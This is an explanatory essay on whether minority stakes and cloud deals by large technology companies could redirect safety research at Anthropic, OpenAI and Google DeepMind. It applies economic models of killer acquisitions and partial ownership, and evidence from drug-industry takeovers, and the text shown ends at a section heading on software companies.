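# Do investments by large technology companies redirect the research of safety-focused AI labs?

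## Who invests in which labs, and what would count as redirection

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. All three grew out of groups whose founders warned early that the technology could be dangerous and said they wanted to make it safe. They now depend on much larger technology companies for money and computing power. Some of those companies own shares in a lab while also renting it the computers it trains on and selling AI products that compete with its own. Studies of company takeovers have found that buyers sometimes shelve or reshape the research they acquire. It is much less clear whether a company that owns only part of a lab has a similar effect on its safety research, meaning work on making AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, and on testing them for danger.

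Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. Amazon and Google together owned 28% of it when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) also lists Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia as backers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015. Microsoft first invested in it in 2019 and gained a prominent cloud-computing customer through the deal, according to Bass's *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI* (2019). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced further investment from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. Google is the sole owner of Google DeepMind, having bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014.

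Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are incumbents, established companies that already sell products or infrastructure in the labs' market. A stake is a portion of a company's ownership, and a minority stake is anything under half, with or without votes. An investment is strategic when the investor is also the lab's supplier, customer, reseller or rival. A pension fund and a cloud company that buy shares in a lab both want the shares to rise, but the cloud company also cares which chips the lab uses, where the lab's customers buy, and how the lab's models compare with its own. Anthropic told prospective shareholders, in a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) calls the stakes hedges on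 the incumbents' own AI work, and thinks they stop short of control only because control would alarm regulators.

### Why a safety lab takes the money

AI models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computing power, which is expensive. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, concluded that donations would not cover the cost. In March 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control that could take outside investment and pay a capped return. It said it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft invested its first $1 billion four months later.

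Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a lab that cares mainly about safety cannot do its research cheaply, on small models or on another company's. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human supervise them. Researchers also need to see how a method's behaviour changes as models grow, and if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. Paying for access to another company's model is not enough, because researchers need a model in house to retrain it or study its inner workings. The essay also guesses that the computation behind the largest models might grow a thousandfold in five years, which would keep raising costs for a lab that accepts this reasoning.

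Anthropic conceded that safety-minded research at the frontier might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, the software researcher Andy Matuschak objects that it never discusses the incentives of the founders, funders and staff, all of whom stand to gain from going faster. Matuschak argues that if Anthropic expects to resist those incentives, it owes readers a long justification. This objection does not refute the technical case for large models, but it does show that the argument used to justify the research also brings in the investors.

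Corporate money can also protect research. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, credits Google's money with letting DeepMind's scientists pursue long-term research without worrying much about revenue. The biography also recounts that Hassabis and a co-founder tried for years to take DeepMind out of Google, so the limits on that freedom evidently mattered to them.

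### What an outsider can observe

A lab's research agenda is how it divides people, computing power and publication among research questions. Mission statements are poor evidence of the agenda because they can stay the same while it changes. Staff numbers are better evidence. In 2019 OpenAI sorted its employees into capabilities (what AI systems can do), safety and policy, and a later count under the same headings would show any shift. The split of computing power would be better still, because a team can do little experimental work without it, but labs seldom publish that split. Outsiders can also read a lab's papers and, where the lab discloses the tests a model must pass before release, see whether they become stricter or looser.

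Each of these measures can mislead. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish research that makes AI more capable, because it does not want to speed up the field. A missing paper may therefore reflect a safety policy, and a count of papers will overstate the share of the lab's research that is about safety. The measures also depend on what counts as safety research. Anthropic separates "alignment capabilities", new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, from "alignment science", which checks whether those methods really work and where they fail. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, belongs to alignment capabilities. It also makes models easier to sell, and Anthropic acknowledges an ongoing dispute over whether developing it was "really" safety research. If a lab moved fifty people from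 alignment science to alignment capabilities, its safety headcount would stay the same, but its agenda would have moved toward work that customers pay for.

Redirection is a change in the research agenda that would not have happened without the investor. The change can be toward safety research as well as away from it. An investor whose money pays for safety researchers the lab could not otherwise have hired has also redirected the lab's research. When Anthropic raised money in early 2026, the announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean state fund that helped lead the round, listed safety and interpretability research first among the uses of the money, ahead of computing and products. The definition depends on what "without the investor" means. The comparison could be with a lab that raised no money, which might have no large models to study, or with one that raised the same sum from a pension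 fund, which would have the models and owe nothing to a cloud company. Only the second comparison isolates what a large technology company adds.

Four things can happen to a project after an investment. An example of such a project is a team's study of whether models conceal their aims from the people testing them.

- The project ends. The lab dissolves the team or takes away its computing power. The extreme case in the literature on takeovers is the killer acquisition, in which a company buys a rival in order to end a competing project.
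- Its aim changes. The team keeps its name and its people, but now looks for the faults that annoy paying customers.
- The lab delays or withholds its results. The work goes on as before, and a paper that would embarrass a product comes out a year late or never.
- Nothing changes.

Outsiders will notice soonest when a lab ends a line of research, because people leave and talk. Only someone who reads the papers closely over several years will notice that the aim of the research has changed. Withheld results are the hardest to detect, because outsiders can't tell a suppressed paper from a failed experiment.

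### How an investor could have an effect

The most obvious way for an investor to redirect a lab's research is through formal power. Shareholders may vote, and a large investor may get a board seat or the right to send a board observer, who attends meetings and sees board papers but does not vote. Anthropic has closed off much of this route. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a class of shares that carry a claim on profits but generally no vote, and names "strategic business partners" as their main holders. But investors can also have formal power without votes. In January 2025, staff at the FTC, the US competition regulator, reported that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic gave the cloud companies certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity.

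An investor can influence a lab that depends on it, even without any formal rights over the lab. It may pay partly in cloud credits, which are computing time in place of cash, and the lab may make a cloud commitment, a promise to buy a set amount of computing from the provider. The FTC's staff found commitments worth billions of dollars in all three partnerships, along with technical obstacles that make it slow to move to another provider. They also raised the possibility that a cloud company might limit a partner's supply. This could reduce safety research even if the provider had no opinion about it, because a lab short of chips has to choose between training its next model, serving its customers and running safety experiments, and the experiments bring in the least money. Labs also depend on cloud companies for sales. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first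 nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. But the cloud companies depend on the labs too, and one that withholds chips from a lab lowers the value of its shares in the lab and loses a very large customer.

Partnerships can also give investors information about a lab. According to FTC staff, cloud partners can see models, development methods, confidential chip plans, and customer and revenue figures. One cloud company wrote internally that a partnership would let it learn the "art" of refining such models faster than if it waited for its own models to mature. This information does not by itself change a lab's research, but it can let an investor object to projects it would otherwise not know about, and a lab that expects a competitor to read its results may share fewer of them.

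An investor can try to influence a lab without a contract, including by persuading people outside the lab. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (Nellis, 2026) reports, based on one unnamed person, that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who told senior US officials in June 2026 of security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models, shortly before the government acted against the models. The report does not establish that Jassy changed the outcome or that his motive was commercial, and he may simply have been worried. It does suggest that a shareholder without a vote can still get officials to listen to its concerns about how dangerous a lab's models are.

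The last route is anticipation, in which a lab adjusts to what it thinks investors want before any investor has asked. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees signs of this in Anthropic's filing. He argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, so as to sound as much as possible like a normal company. That is a judgement about the tone of a document for the whole stock market, and a company can soften its tone without changing what its researchers work on. Still, anticipation is the route that would leave the least evidence, since there would be no votes or letters to document it.

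### One closed team, six explanations

A lab might close its team on concealed aims and lose twenty researchers a year after a cloud company invests in it. The timing would be consistent with the investor having caused these changes, but equally consistent with other explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Investor influence | Messages, board papers or contract terms tie the investor to the decision; other labs make similar cuts after the same investor arrives, while labs without it do not |
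| Competition | Labs with quite different backers make similar cuts after the same rival product comes out |
| Need for revenue | The cut follows a shortage of cash; labs with purely financial investors do the same |
| Government pressure | The cut follows an order, a threat or a public contract; labs under other governments keep their teams |
| Scientific judgement | Poor results came first; university researchers drop the same line of work; the lab moves the people and machines to other safety projects |
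| Selection | The team was already shrinking, or the lab had already planned to close it, before the investment |

A selection effect is a difference that exists because investors chose certain labs, rather than because the investors changed them. A cloud company looks for a lab that will buy a lot of computing and sell a lot of software, so it tends to find one that is already turning from research toward products. The safety team at such a lab might have closed under any owner. Records from the years before the investment are the best way to check for this effect.

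When a lab closes a project, the easiest explanation it can offer is scientific judgement, and sometimes that will be true. A good safety lab ought to close projects that fail, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had little attachment to its research plans and would change direction if other work looked more promising. The stated reason for a closure is therefore weak evidence on its own, and it is more useful to find out where the people and computing power went.

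Some of the explanations also overlap. A lab may need revenue because it has promised to buy computing from its investor, so the need for revenue and the investor's influence are both causes. Government pressure may begin with an investor's call to an official. In such cases, it is useful to ask how much smaller the cut in research would have been if a pension fund had invested the same money.

Google owns one of the three labs outright, and Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both of the others. The natural way to test whether such investments redirect research would be to compare labs that have incumbent investors with similar labs that have none, but all three labs here have incumbent backing.

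## Why an investor might want a lab's research changed

All three labs have backing from large technology companies, so none can serve as an unbacked comparison. It therefore helps to work out in advance which changes an incumbent would profit from. Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which a company takes over a start-up that threatens its product.

### The replacement effect

A company that already sells a product gains less from a rival innovation than an independent firm does, because some of the new sales replace its existing ones. Economists call this the replacement effect and trace it to a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) builds a model of takeovers around this effect and tests it on drug projects.

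Suppose an incumbent earns 100. A start-up has a half-finished project that would cost another 40 to complete and would then earn 60, partly by taking customers from the incumbent, whose earnings would fall to 70. An independent start-up would finish the project because it would gain 60 − 40 = 20. A company that owned both businesses would earn 70 + 60 − 40 = 90 if it finished the project and 100 if it didn't, so it would drop the project.

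The incumbent can even profit from buying the start-up to close it. The start-up's owners will accept any price above 20, and the incumbent would lose 30 if the project went ahead. A price of 25 therefore leaves both sides 5 better off, but customers never get the product.

In the full model, success is uncertain and an abandoned project may have some resale value. An owner continues a project when ρΔ − k ≥ L, where ρ is the chance of success, Δ the extra profit that success would bring the owner, k the remaining cost and L the resale value. In the example, ρ is 1 and L is 0. Δ is 60 for the independent start-up but only 30 for the incumbent, whose total earnings before costs would rise from 100 to 130. The start-up would therefore finish any project with a remaining cost of up to 60, while the incumbent would finish only those costing up to 30, so killer acquisitions occur when the remaining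 cost is above 30 but no more than 60.

Competition narrows that gap, because a new product then takes a little profit from each of many companies. If this incumbent lost only 10, it would earn 90 + 60 − 40 = 110 with the project and would finish it. The gap also narrows when the old product will soon earn much less, as a drug does when its patent expires. AI models have no such expiry date, but newer models quickly overtake them, so an incumbent should have less to protect. An incumbent may also finish the product if it is much better than the start-up at developing it.

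An incumbent that acquires a start-up may put more money into the start-up's rival project than the start-up would have. In the model in *How Do Start-up Acquisitions Affect the Direction of Innovation?* (Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova, 2021), a start-up whose project fails can still sell a lower-quality product, so success replaces some income it could have earned anyway. When that loss is large enough, the acquirer invests more than the start-up would.

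### A share of the profits without a say

An investor that owns 15% of the start-up, without votes, receives 3 of the start-up's profit of 20 and loses 30 on its own product. It would be 27 better off if the project stopped, but it has no power to stop it. The shares make the investor less hostile to the project, because an incumbent with no stake would lose the full 30, while one that owned the whole start-up would lose only 10.

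Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, distinguish financial interest, a claim on a company's profits, from corporate control, power over its decisions. A non-voting share gives its holder a financial interest without control. They find that control over a rival can do more harm when the controlling company owns only part of it than when it owns all of it, because a part-owner bears only part of the cost of holding the rival back. In the example, if the project cost 25 to finish instead of 40, a full owner would finish it, because the project's profit of 35 (60 − 25) would exceed the 30 lost in the owner's existing business. A 15% holder with the power to decide would stop it, because its share of that profit would be only 5.25 and it would still lose the 30.

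An investor's influence usually falls somewhere between none and full control. Economists who build on this work often represent it as a weight that the company's managers place on the investor's other profits. If the weight is one half, managers count the investor's loss of 30 as 15 and still go ahead, because the company gains 20. They stop once the weight passes two-thirds. Influence should therefore change close decisions first and leave very profitable projects alone. But nobody can work out the weight from a list of shareholders. Almost two decades after the original paper, O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, still described knowledge of how ownership translates into control as unsettled.

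An investor without control can also pay for the change it wants. If it offered the start-up 25 to drop the project, the start-up would be 5 better off than if it went ahead, and the investor would spend less than the 27 it would otherwise lose. Openly paying a competitor to withdraw a product would risk antitrust action, so the investor could instead offer a discount on next year's computing, which would look like ordinary business.

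### When the investor also sells the computing

Now suppose the start-up is an AI lab and spends the 40 on the investor's own cloud. If the investor keeps 75% of that as profit, it earns 30 on the sale. Its position becomes 3 − 30 + 30 = +3, so it wants the project to go ahead.

In general, the investor gains sG + mC − D, where s is its share of the lab, G is the lab's gain, C is the change in the lab's spending on the investor's cloud, m is the profit margin on that spending, and D is the damage to the investor's other products. With the numbers above, the investor favours the project only if m is higher than 67.5%.

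That is a high bar. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division earned an operating income of $17.77 billion on sales of $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 39%. At that rate the investor would make roughly 15.5 on the lab's computing and would still be 11.5 worse off overall. An average margin is only a rough guide, because the profit from serving the lab depends on spare capacity. Renting out machines that would otherwise stand idle earns more than the average margin. When every machine is already busy, the lab displaces another customer and the investor gains almost nothing. A cloud company that is short of chips therefore has much the same motives as any other competitor with a stake.

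Cloud sales also change an investor's attitude to waste. Grogan (2026) argues in an openly polemical preprint, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, that ordinary venture investors press a company to save computing, and that this pressure disappears when the investor is also the supplier. By the rule above, the investor gains from waste only when its margin exceeds its share. An investor with a 15% share and a 39% margin loses 15 cents as a shareholder on each wasted dollar and earns 39 cents as a supplier. Safety experiments that need a lot of computing could benefit, since the investor profits from them whether or not they produce anything.

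### When the lab wants to pause

Most safety research doesn't compete with an investor's products, so the replacement effect gives the investor little reason to object to it. An exception would be a study that found the same dangerous flaw in both the lab's model and the investor's. Conflict is more likely when safety research delays a release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that postpones a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

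Suppose the lab considers pausing a release to run more tests. The pause would cost it 10, after allowing for the computing it saves, and would avert accidents with an expected cost to the lab of 12, so the lab would gain 2 and should pause. But the lab would also spend 8 less on the investor's cloud. At a 75% margin, the investor would lose 6 in cloud profit and gain 0.3 through its shares, leaving it 5.7 worse off. The investor would oppose the pause at any margin above 3.75%, so this result depends much less on the assumed margin than the one for the rival project.

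The table shows what the investor gains or loses if the lab goes ahead with each plan.

| Investor's share of the lab | Rival project, no cloud sales | Rival project, 39% margin | Rival project, 75% margin | Pause, 39% margin | Pause, 75% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | −14.5 | 0 | −3.1 | −6 |
| 15% | −27 | −11.5 | +3 | −2.8 | −5.7 |
| 100% | −10 | +5.5 | +20 | −1.1 | −4 |

A larger share in the lab brings the investor's view closer to the lab's in every column. The conflict comes from the investor's other business. A pension fund with a 15% share and no such business would gain 3 from the project and 0.3 from the pause, so it would agree with the lab on both.

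The investor's objection to the pause depends on several assumptions, some of which will often be false. The example treats the 8 in cloud purchases as lost for good. The investor loses very little if the lab buys the same computing three months later, or if another customer rents the machines in the meantime, perhaps a competing lab in which the investor also holds shares.

The example also assumes that an accident would hurt only the lab. An investor that resells the lab's models, or builds them into its own products, could also be badly hurt. If the pause removed a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the investor 600, it would be worth 6 to the investor, just enough to change its mind. An investor whose shares in the lab are worth a lot also has good reason to fear an accident that would ruin the lab. Xinhua reports that Amazon recorded pretax gains of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic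 investment in the third quarter of 2025, when its whole cloud division had an operating income of $11.43 billion.

Safety can also make a product easier to sell. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The supplier still has a reason to make the model safer, because agencies will pay more for one that causes them less trouble. But it may invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit when they negotiate the price. An investor that shares in the supplier's revenue would have the same reason to support safety work. The paper covers everyday errors that become rarer with more training data, and explicitly excludes catastrophes.

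Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harm that is spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and much of the potential harm from AI would fall on third parties. If an accident would cause the public losses of 50, neither the lab nor its investor counts them. This also makes it easy to blame an investor wrongly, because the lab would have skipped the pause under any owner if its own expected losses had been 9 instead of 12.

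### Research aimed at a likely buyer

A start-up can also choose its projects with a future buyer in mind. *Antitrust Limits on Startup Acquisitions* (Bryan and Hovenkamp, 2020) models a market with a dominant leader and a weaker competitor. A start-up invents a better component and can sell itself to either company or license the invention to both. When the leader is far enough ahead, any improvement in the weaker company's product lowers the two companies' combined profits, because it makes them compete harder. The leader can therefore outbid its competitor and keeps the component to itself. Start-ups that foresee this favour inventions that improve the leader's product, even when customers would gain more from a different invention.

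*Startup Acquisitions, Error Costs, and Antitrust Policy* uses smartphones as an example. Unbreakable glass would improve every phone, but an alternative to a part that the leading manufacturer has patented would only help the other manufacturers catch up. The leader might buy the alternative to keep it away from them, but it would pay less for it than for the glass, so inventors have less reason to work on the alternative.

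Dijk and colleagues find that the prospect of being bought by an incumbent can move a start-up's research toward or away from challenging that incumbent. In their model, the start-up divides a fixed budget between a challenging project and one in an unrelated market. A merger raises the two companies' joint profits by ending competition between them, and the start-up bargains for part of the increase. Suppose the merger would add 20 if the challenging project had succeeded and 8 if it had failed, and the start-up gets half. Success then earns it an extra 6 from the merger, so it moves money into the challenging project. If the figures were reversed, it would move money out. Either shift may help or hurt customers, depending on which project they needed more.

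In the follow-up, *Start-up acquisitions, strategic R&D, and the entrant's and incumbent's direction of innovation* (2024), the incumbent also chooses what to research. It may move its researchers into the contested market because it expects to own that market after a takeover. This makes the market less attractive to the start-up, which then directs its research elsewhere. Cloud companies that build their own AI models while investing in labs could have a similar effect without asking the labs to change their research.

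None of these papers models a minority stake in an AI lab. Their reasoning still applies if the lab expects to need the investor again, for its next funding round or a larger supply of chips, and picks research that will make the investor more generous. It applies less well to a lab with many other willing backers.

Start-ups also have some choice of investor. *A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) presents a model in which a start-up does best with a strategic investor when its product complements the investor's, and prefers an independent venture capitalist when the product is a mild substitute. AI labs fit both descriptions because they buy computing from the cloud companies and compete with those companies' models. If Hellmann is right, labs that expect serious conflict with an incumbent will tend to avoid its money. The incumbent would then have smaller effects on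 the labs that accept its money than it would have on a lab chosen at random.

Arping and Falconieri (2009) argue in *Strategic versus Financial Investors* that an investor's strategic aims can make it harder to carry out a threat to end a project that is doing badly. This is nearly the opposite of the concern about killer acquisitions. The cloud example shows how it could happen. A project that costs 40 in computing, earns 38 and competes with nobody loses the lab 2. A pension fund with a 15% stake would want it stopped. A cloud company with the same stake and a 39% margin on computing would make about 15 from the project, and would be happy for it to continue.

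### What the later evidence can test

If the replacement effect is at work, cuts should fall mainly on projects that compete with the investor's own products, and should be deepest where the investor has few competitors. Research on whether models conceal their aims would then be fairly safe, unless the findings embarrassed the investor. Equal cuts to competing and non-competing work would point to another cause, such as a shortage of cash. Competition may not protect researchers the way it protects projects. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models companies that buy start-ups to hoard their staff. In the model, this hoarding arises only with two or more incumbents, and can at first get worse as their number grows.

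A non-voting stake should have little effect on a lab's research by itself. Any effect should appear where the investor also has board rights, controls a supply of chips that the lab cannot easily replace, or is about to negotiate a new contract. If research changed just as much at labs whose incumbent investors were purely passive, either the formal terms would be a poor guide to control or the labs would be anticipating what their investors wanted.

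An investor's interest in cloud sales probably affects some kinds of safety work more than others. Large experiments bring the investor revenue, so it has no reason to oppose them. Longer testing before a release, and rules that allow a lab to stop training or withhold a model, can cost the investor revenue. The investor would probably also favor work on errors that annoy customers over work on harm to outsiders. A lab under this pressure might keep all its safety researchers, and even hire more, while shortening the tests that could delay a launch.

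A lab that is trying to attract an investor may change its research plans before the deal closes. A study comparing it with labs that have purely financial investors would then find no effect if it started on the day of the investment, because it would treat the changed agenda as the lab's normal one.

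## What happens to research after a full acquisition

A takeover gives the buyer control of the company, so it shows what incumbents do with acquired research when they are free to change it. Economists also have much better data on takeovers than on minority stakes. The most detailed data come from the drug industry, where projects pass through standard stages and outsiders can follow them from one owner to the next.

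### Drug projects that compete with the buyer's own

Cunningham and colleagues tested their model of killer acquisitions on 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. They used a commercial database that logs events in each project's development, such as a patent application or a new clinical trial, regardless of who owns it. About 22% of the projects changed owners because another company bought the firm that started them.

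To test for the replacement effect, the economists counted a project as overlapping when the buyer already sold or was developing a drug that treated the same condition through the same biological mechanism. For example, two blood-pressure drugs that both block calcium channels overlap, but two that lower blood pressure in different ways do not, partly because doctors may prescribe them together or to different patients. By this test, 23% of the acquired projects overlapped.

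Companies seldom announce that they have dropped a drug, so the economists recorded whether each project showed any sign of development in a given year. The average chance was 19.9%. After a takeover, the adjusted rate was 17.5% for projects that did not overlap and 13.4% for those that did. Overlapping projects were therefore 4.1 percentage points, or 23.4%, less likely to continue. Both groups had progressed at similar rates in the years before the takeover, so buyers do not seem to have picked overlapping projects that were already failing. Most of the gap came from projects that stopped at once and never resumed.

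As the theory predicts, the gap appeared in markets with few competing drugs, where overlapping projects were 36.3% less likely to continue than other acquired projects. There was no detectable gap in more crowded markets, although the difference between the two kinds of market is only marginally significant in the main test. The gap also seemed smaller when the buyer's own patent had less than five years left, but this result is less certain because the sample is small and the effect is clear in only one of two versions of the test.

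The best evidence about motive comes from deals near a reporting threshold. US companies must notify regulators of large mergers in advance, but drug deals worth less than about $200 million, a threshold adjusted each year for changes in national output, usually escape review. Deals with overlapping projects cluster just below the threshold, while other deals do not. Of the projects in deals up to 5% below it, only 1.8% reached the market and buyers dropped 94.6%. Just above it, 9.1% reached the market and buyers dropped 83.3%. The economists repeated the comparison around an arbitrary value of $150 million and found no significant difference. The outcome figures cover all deals near the threshold, overlapping or not, but there is no obvious scientific reason for drugs to fail more often just below a legal threshold.

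### Why most takeovers are not killer acquisitions

The economists estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. For the lower figure, they assume that development never continues after a killer acquisition, and that other overlapping projects continue at 17.5%, the same rate as in takeovers without overlap. If *n* is the share of killer acquisitions among overlapping takeovers, the continuation rate observed in those takeovers, 13.4%, must equal (1 − *n*) × 17.5%, which makes *n* 23.4%. Since 22.7% of acquired projects overlap, killer acquisitions make up 0.234 × 0.227, or 5.3%, of all acquisitions, about 46 a year. The higher figure assumes that the other overlapping projects would have continued at 19.9%, which raises *n* to about 33% and the share of all acquisitions to 7.4%, or 63 a year.

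More than nine in ten acquisitions were not made to shut down a competing project. Most acquired projects did not compete closely with anything the buyer had, so the buyer did not have that motive. Even among those that did, the estimate implies that at least two-thirds went to buyers who treated them like any other project.

The economists call their estimate conservative because a buyer might keep a project barely alive instead of ending it, and because the benefits of combining two similar research programmes could hide some of the harm. But they also attribute the whole gap to killing, so any innocent reason for dropping overlapping projects would lower the estimate. They checked several such reasons. The gap was larger when the acquired company had a single drug, which counts against the idea that buyers were just keeping the best projects from a bundle. Buyers' later drugs were no more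 chemically similar to the acquired ones than their earlier drugs had been, so they don't seem to have wanted the technology. They don't seem to have wanted the scientists either, since only 22% of the acquired firms' inventors went on to work for the buyer, and those inventors' patenting fell by about 30%. Buyers also didn't pay less for overlapping companies, as they would have if they were picking up failed projects cheaply.

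*“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, an article from an economic consultancy, offers an innocent explanation that is harder to dismiss. A company that already works on a similar drug may recognise sooner that the acquired drug will fail. This could account for the basic gap, but it does not explain why the gap disappears in crowded markets or why overlapping deals cluster below the reporting threshold.

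### The European Commission's search

The European Commission paid for a broader search that also included licences and research agreements. In *Ex-post evaluation*, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) identified 6,315 drug-industry deals from 2014 to 2018 and could establish what 3,193 of them covered. In 240 deals, the parties had closely overlapping projects, and in 183 of those, at least one overlapping project stopped afterwards. A project counted as stopped if a trial registry recorded its end or if it showed no activity for two years.

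Most drug projects fail under any owner, so the acquisitions may not explain all of the 183 cases in 240, or 76%. The researchers therefore set aside the cases with an apparent clinical or technical reason, which left 92 deals. They then read company reports, press coverage and technical papers on about half of these, and found three deals in which the drug was still in development. The remaining 89 deals are 37% of those with an overlap and just under 3% of those whose coverage was known.

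| Type of deal | Share of overlapping deals followed by an unexplained stop | Deals per year that still needed scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers and acquisitions | 54% | 3.4 |
| Research agreements | 43% | 7.4 |
| Asset purchases | 33% | 0.8 |
| Licences | 27% | 5.2 |

Buccirossi and colleagues concluded that public information is usually not enough to tell whether each of the 89 deals was a killer acquisition, and that an investigator would need the companies' internal documents. They also tried using machine learning to pick out suspicious deals in advance, but the deals it selected were just as ambiguous as the rest.

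Takeovers have the highest rate of unexplained stops, as expected if control matters. The rate for research agreements is not much lower, but the researchers could not see what rights those agreements gave each side. They also did not examine whether minority shareholdings could give an investor the motive and the power to end a project.

### The case that takeovers help

Takeovers can also save research that a small company could not afford to finish. In *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation*, Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues (2025) followed 33,099 drug projects begun between 1995 and 2024. Of the projects that changed owners during development, 7.7% reached the US market, compared with 3.9% of the others. Adjusting for disease type, drug type and similar factors lowered the first figure to 5.9%.

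All six authors work for Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that sells economic analysis and expert testimony for competition disputes. Companies defending mergers buy such work, so the consultancy has a commercial interest in evidence that mergers help innovation. The authors say the views are their own.

They acknowledge that buyers may simply choose promising projects. To address this selection effect, they compared small companies' projects according to who bought them. Projects reached the market 9.2% of the time when the buyer had already launched a drug, and 3.3% of the time when it had not. They take this as support for the idea that established companies bring money, manufacturing and experience with regulators. The pattern held for projects bought within three years of their start, when it is hard for anyone to predict which will succeed.

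This counts against the idea that large drug companies generally buy small ones to shut them down, because companies with a drug on the market are the ones with something to protect. But it is compatible with the killer-acquisition estimate. Suppose takeovers raised the launch rate from 4% to 8% for the 77% of projects that do not overlap, and cut it to 2% for the rest. The average would still rise to 6.6%. Al-Chanati and colleagues average over both groups in their main comparisons, so they could easily miss a harmful effect in the smaller group.

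The two teams also seem to have studied different sets of deals. They used the same drug database, but Cunningham and colleagues found that 22% of projects had been acquired, while the Cornerstone team found only 3.5%. The later study includes many recent projects that companies have had less time to buy, but it also matched only 767 of 4,138 deals to a drug developer, so some of its "non-acquired" projects may have been acquired.

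### Research that continues in a different form

A buyer can keep a company's researchers and still change what they produce. Measuring that change requires knowing what the company would have done without the takeover. *Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014) compares companies acquired in friendly mergers with companies whose agreed mergers collapsed for reasons unrelated to their research, such as the 1987 stock market crash. If chance decided which mergers went ahead, the second group shows what the first would have done on its own.

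Seru measured the novelty of a company's research by how often later patents cited its patents. After a merger, novelty fell by about 60% relative to companies whose mergers had failed. The decline occurred in diversifying mergers, in which a company joins a group with different lines of business, but not in mergers within the same line of business. The decline was larger when the buyer's headquarters already moved money actively among its divisions.

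This is nearly the reverse of the killer-acquisition pattern, where the damage is greatest when the two businesses are most alike. Seru's explanation is that researchers know much more about an unusual project than their head office does, and have a reason to exaggerate its prospects if divisions compete for money. Managers who realise this become reluctant to fund unusual projects, even if nobody wants the research to fail. *Firm Boundaries Matter* also reports that conglomerates with more novel research tend to let their divisions control their own research budgets, which fits this account.

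The buyers seem to have known about the problem. They used alliances and joint ventures more after the merger, and about 40% of the fall in novelty came from cases where they did so. Some of the novel work may therefore have moved to outside partners instead of disappearing.

Most of the decline came from the inventors who stayed. The impact of an average inventor's work fell by more than half. Many inventors left after completed mergers, but inventors left at a similar rate when a merger collapsed.

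More recent work on drug companies gives departures a larger role. Ornaghi and Cassi (2026), in *Acquisitions, inventors’ turnover, and innovation*, traced inventors through European patents filed between 1978 and 2015. After a takeover, inventors at the acquired company were 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points more likely to stop patenting and 12.2 to 18.9 points more likely to move to another employer. The most productive inventors were also more likely to leave, so buyers were probably not just getting rid of weaker staff. Inventors who moved produced about 30% fewer patents than similar inventors at companies that had not been acquired. Those who stayed produced nearly one fewer patent each, but the drop was small among those who worked with the buyer's scientists.

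The studies may disagree about departures partly because they used different comparison groups. Ornaghi and Cassi compared acquired companies with companies that had no merger, while Seru compared them with companies that had been through months of merger plans. If the prospect of a takeover is enough to make people leave, only Ornaghi and Cassi's comparison will count those departures as an effect of the deal. Neither study establishes that a buyer intended to end particular research, and Ornaghi and Cassi leave open whether the losses were deliberate or came from a clash of cultures.

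*Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries* compares the text of patents that the same lead inventors filed before and after a merger, which can show a change in direction that a fall in output cannot. The acquired company's inventors moved toward the buyer's work. Their patents became 28.9% to 46.8% more specific to those of the buyer's inventors, measured against other companies that could plausibly have been the buyer. The shift was stronger in some mergers between companies at different stages of the same supply chain, which is also the relationship between a cloud company and an AI lab. Of all these results, the change in patent text is the closest to a direct measurement of redirection. The change may be good for the combined company, since making the two sets of research fit together is an ordinary reason to merge.

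### Apps and software companies

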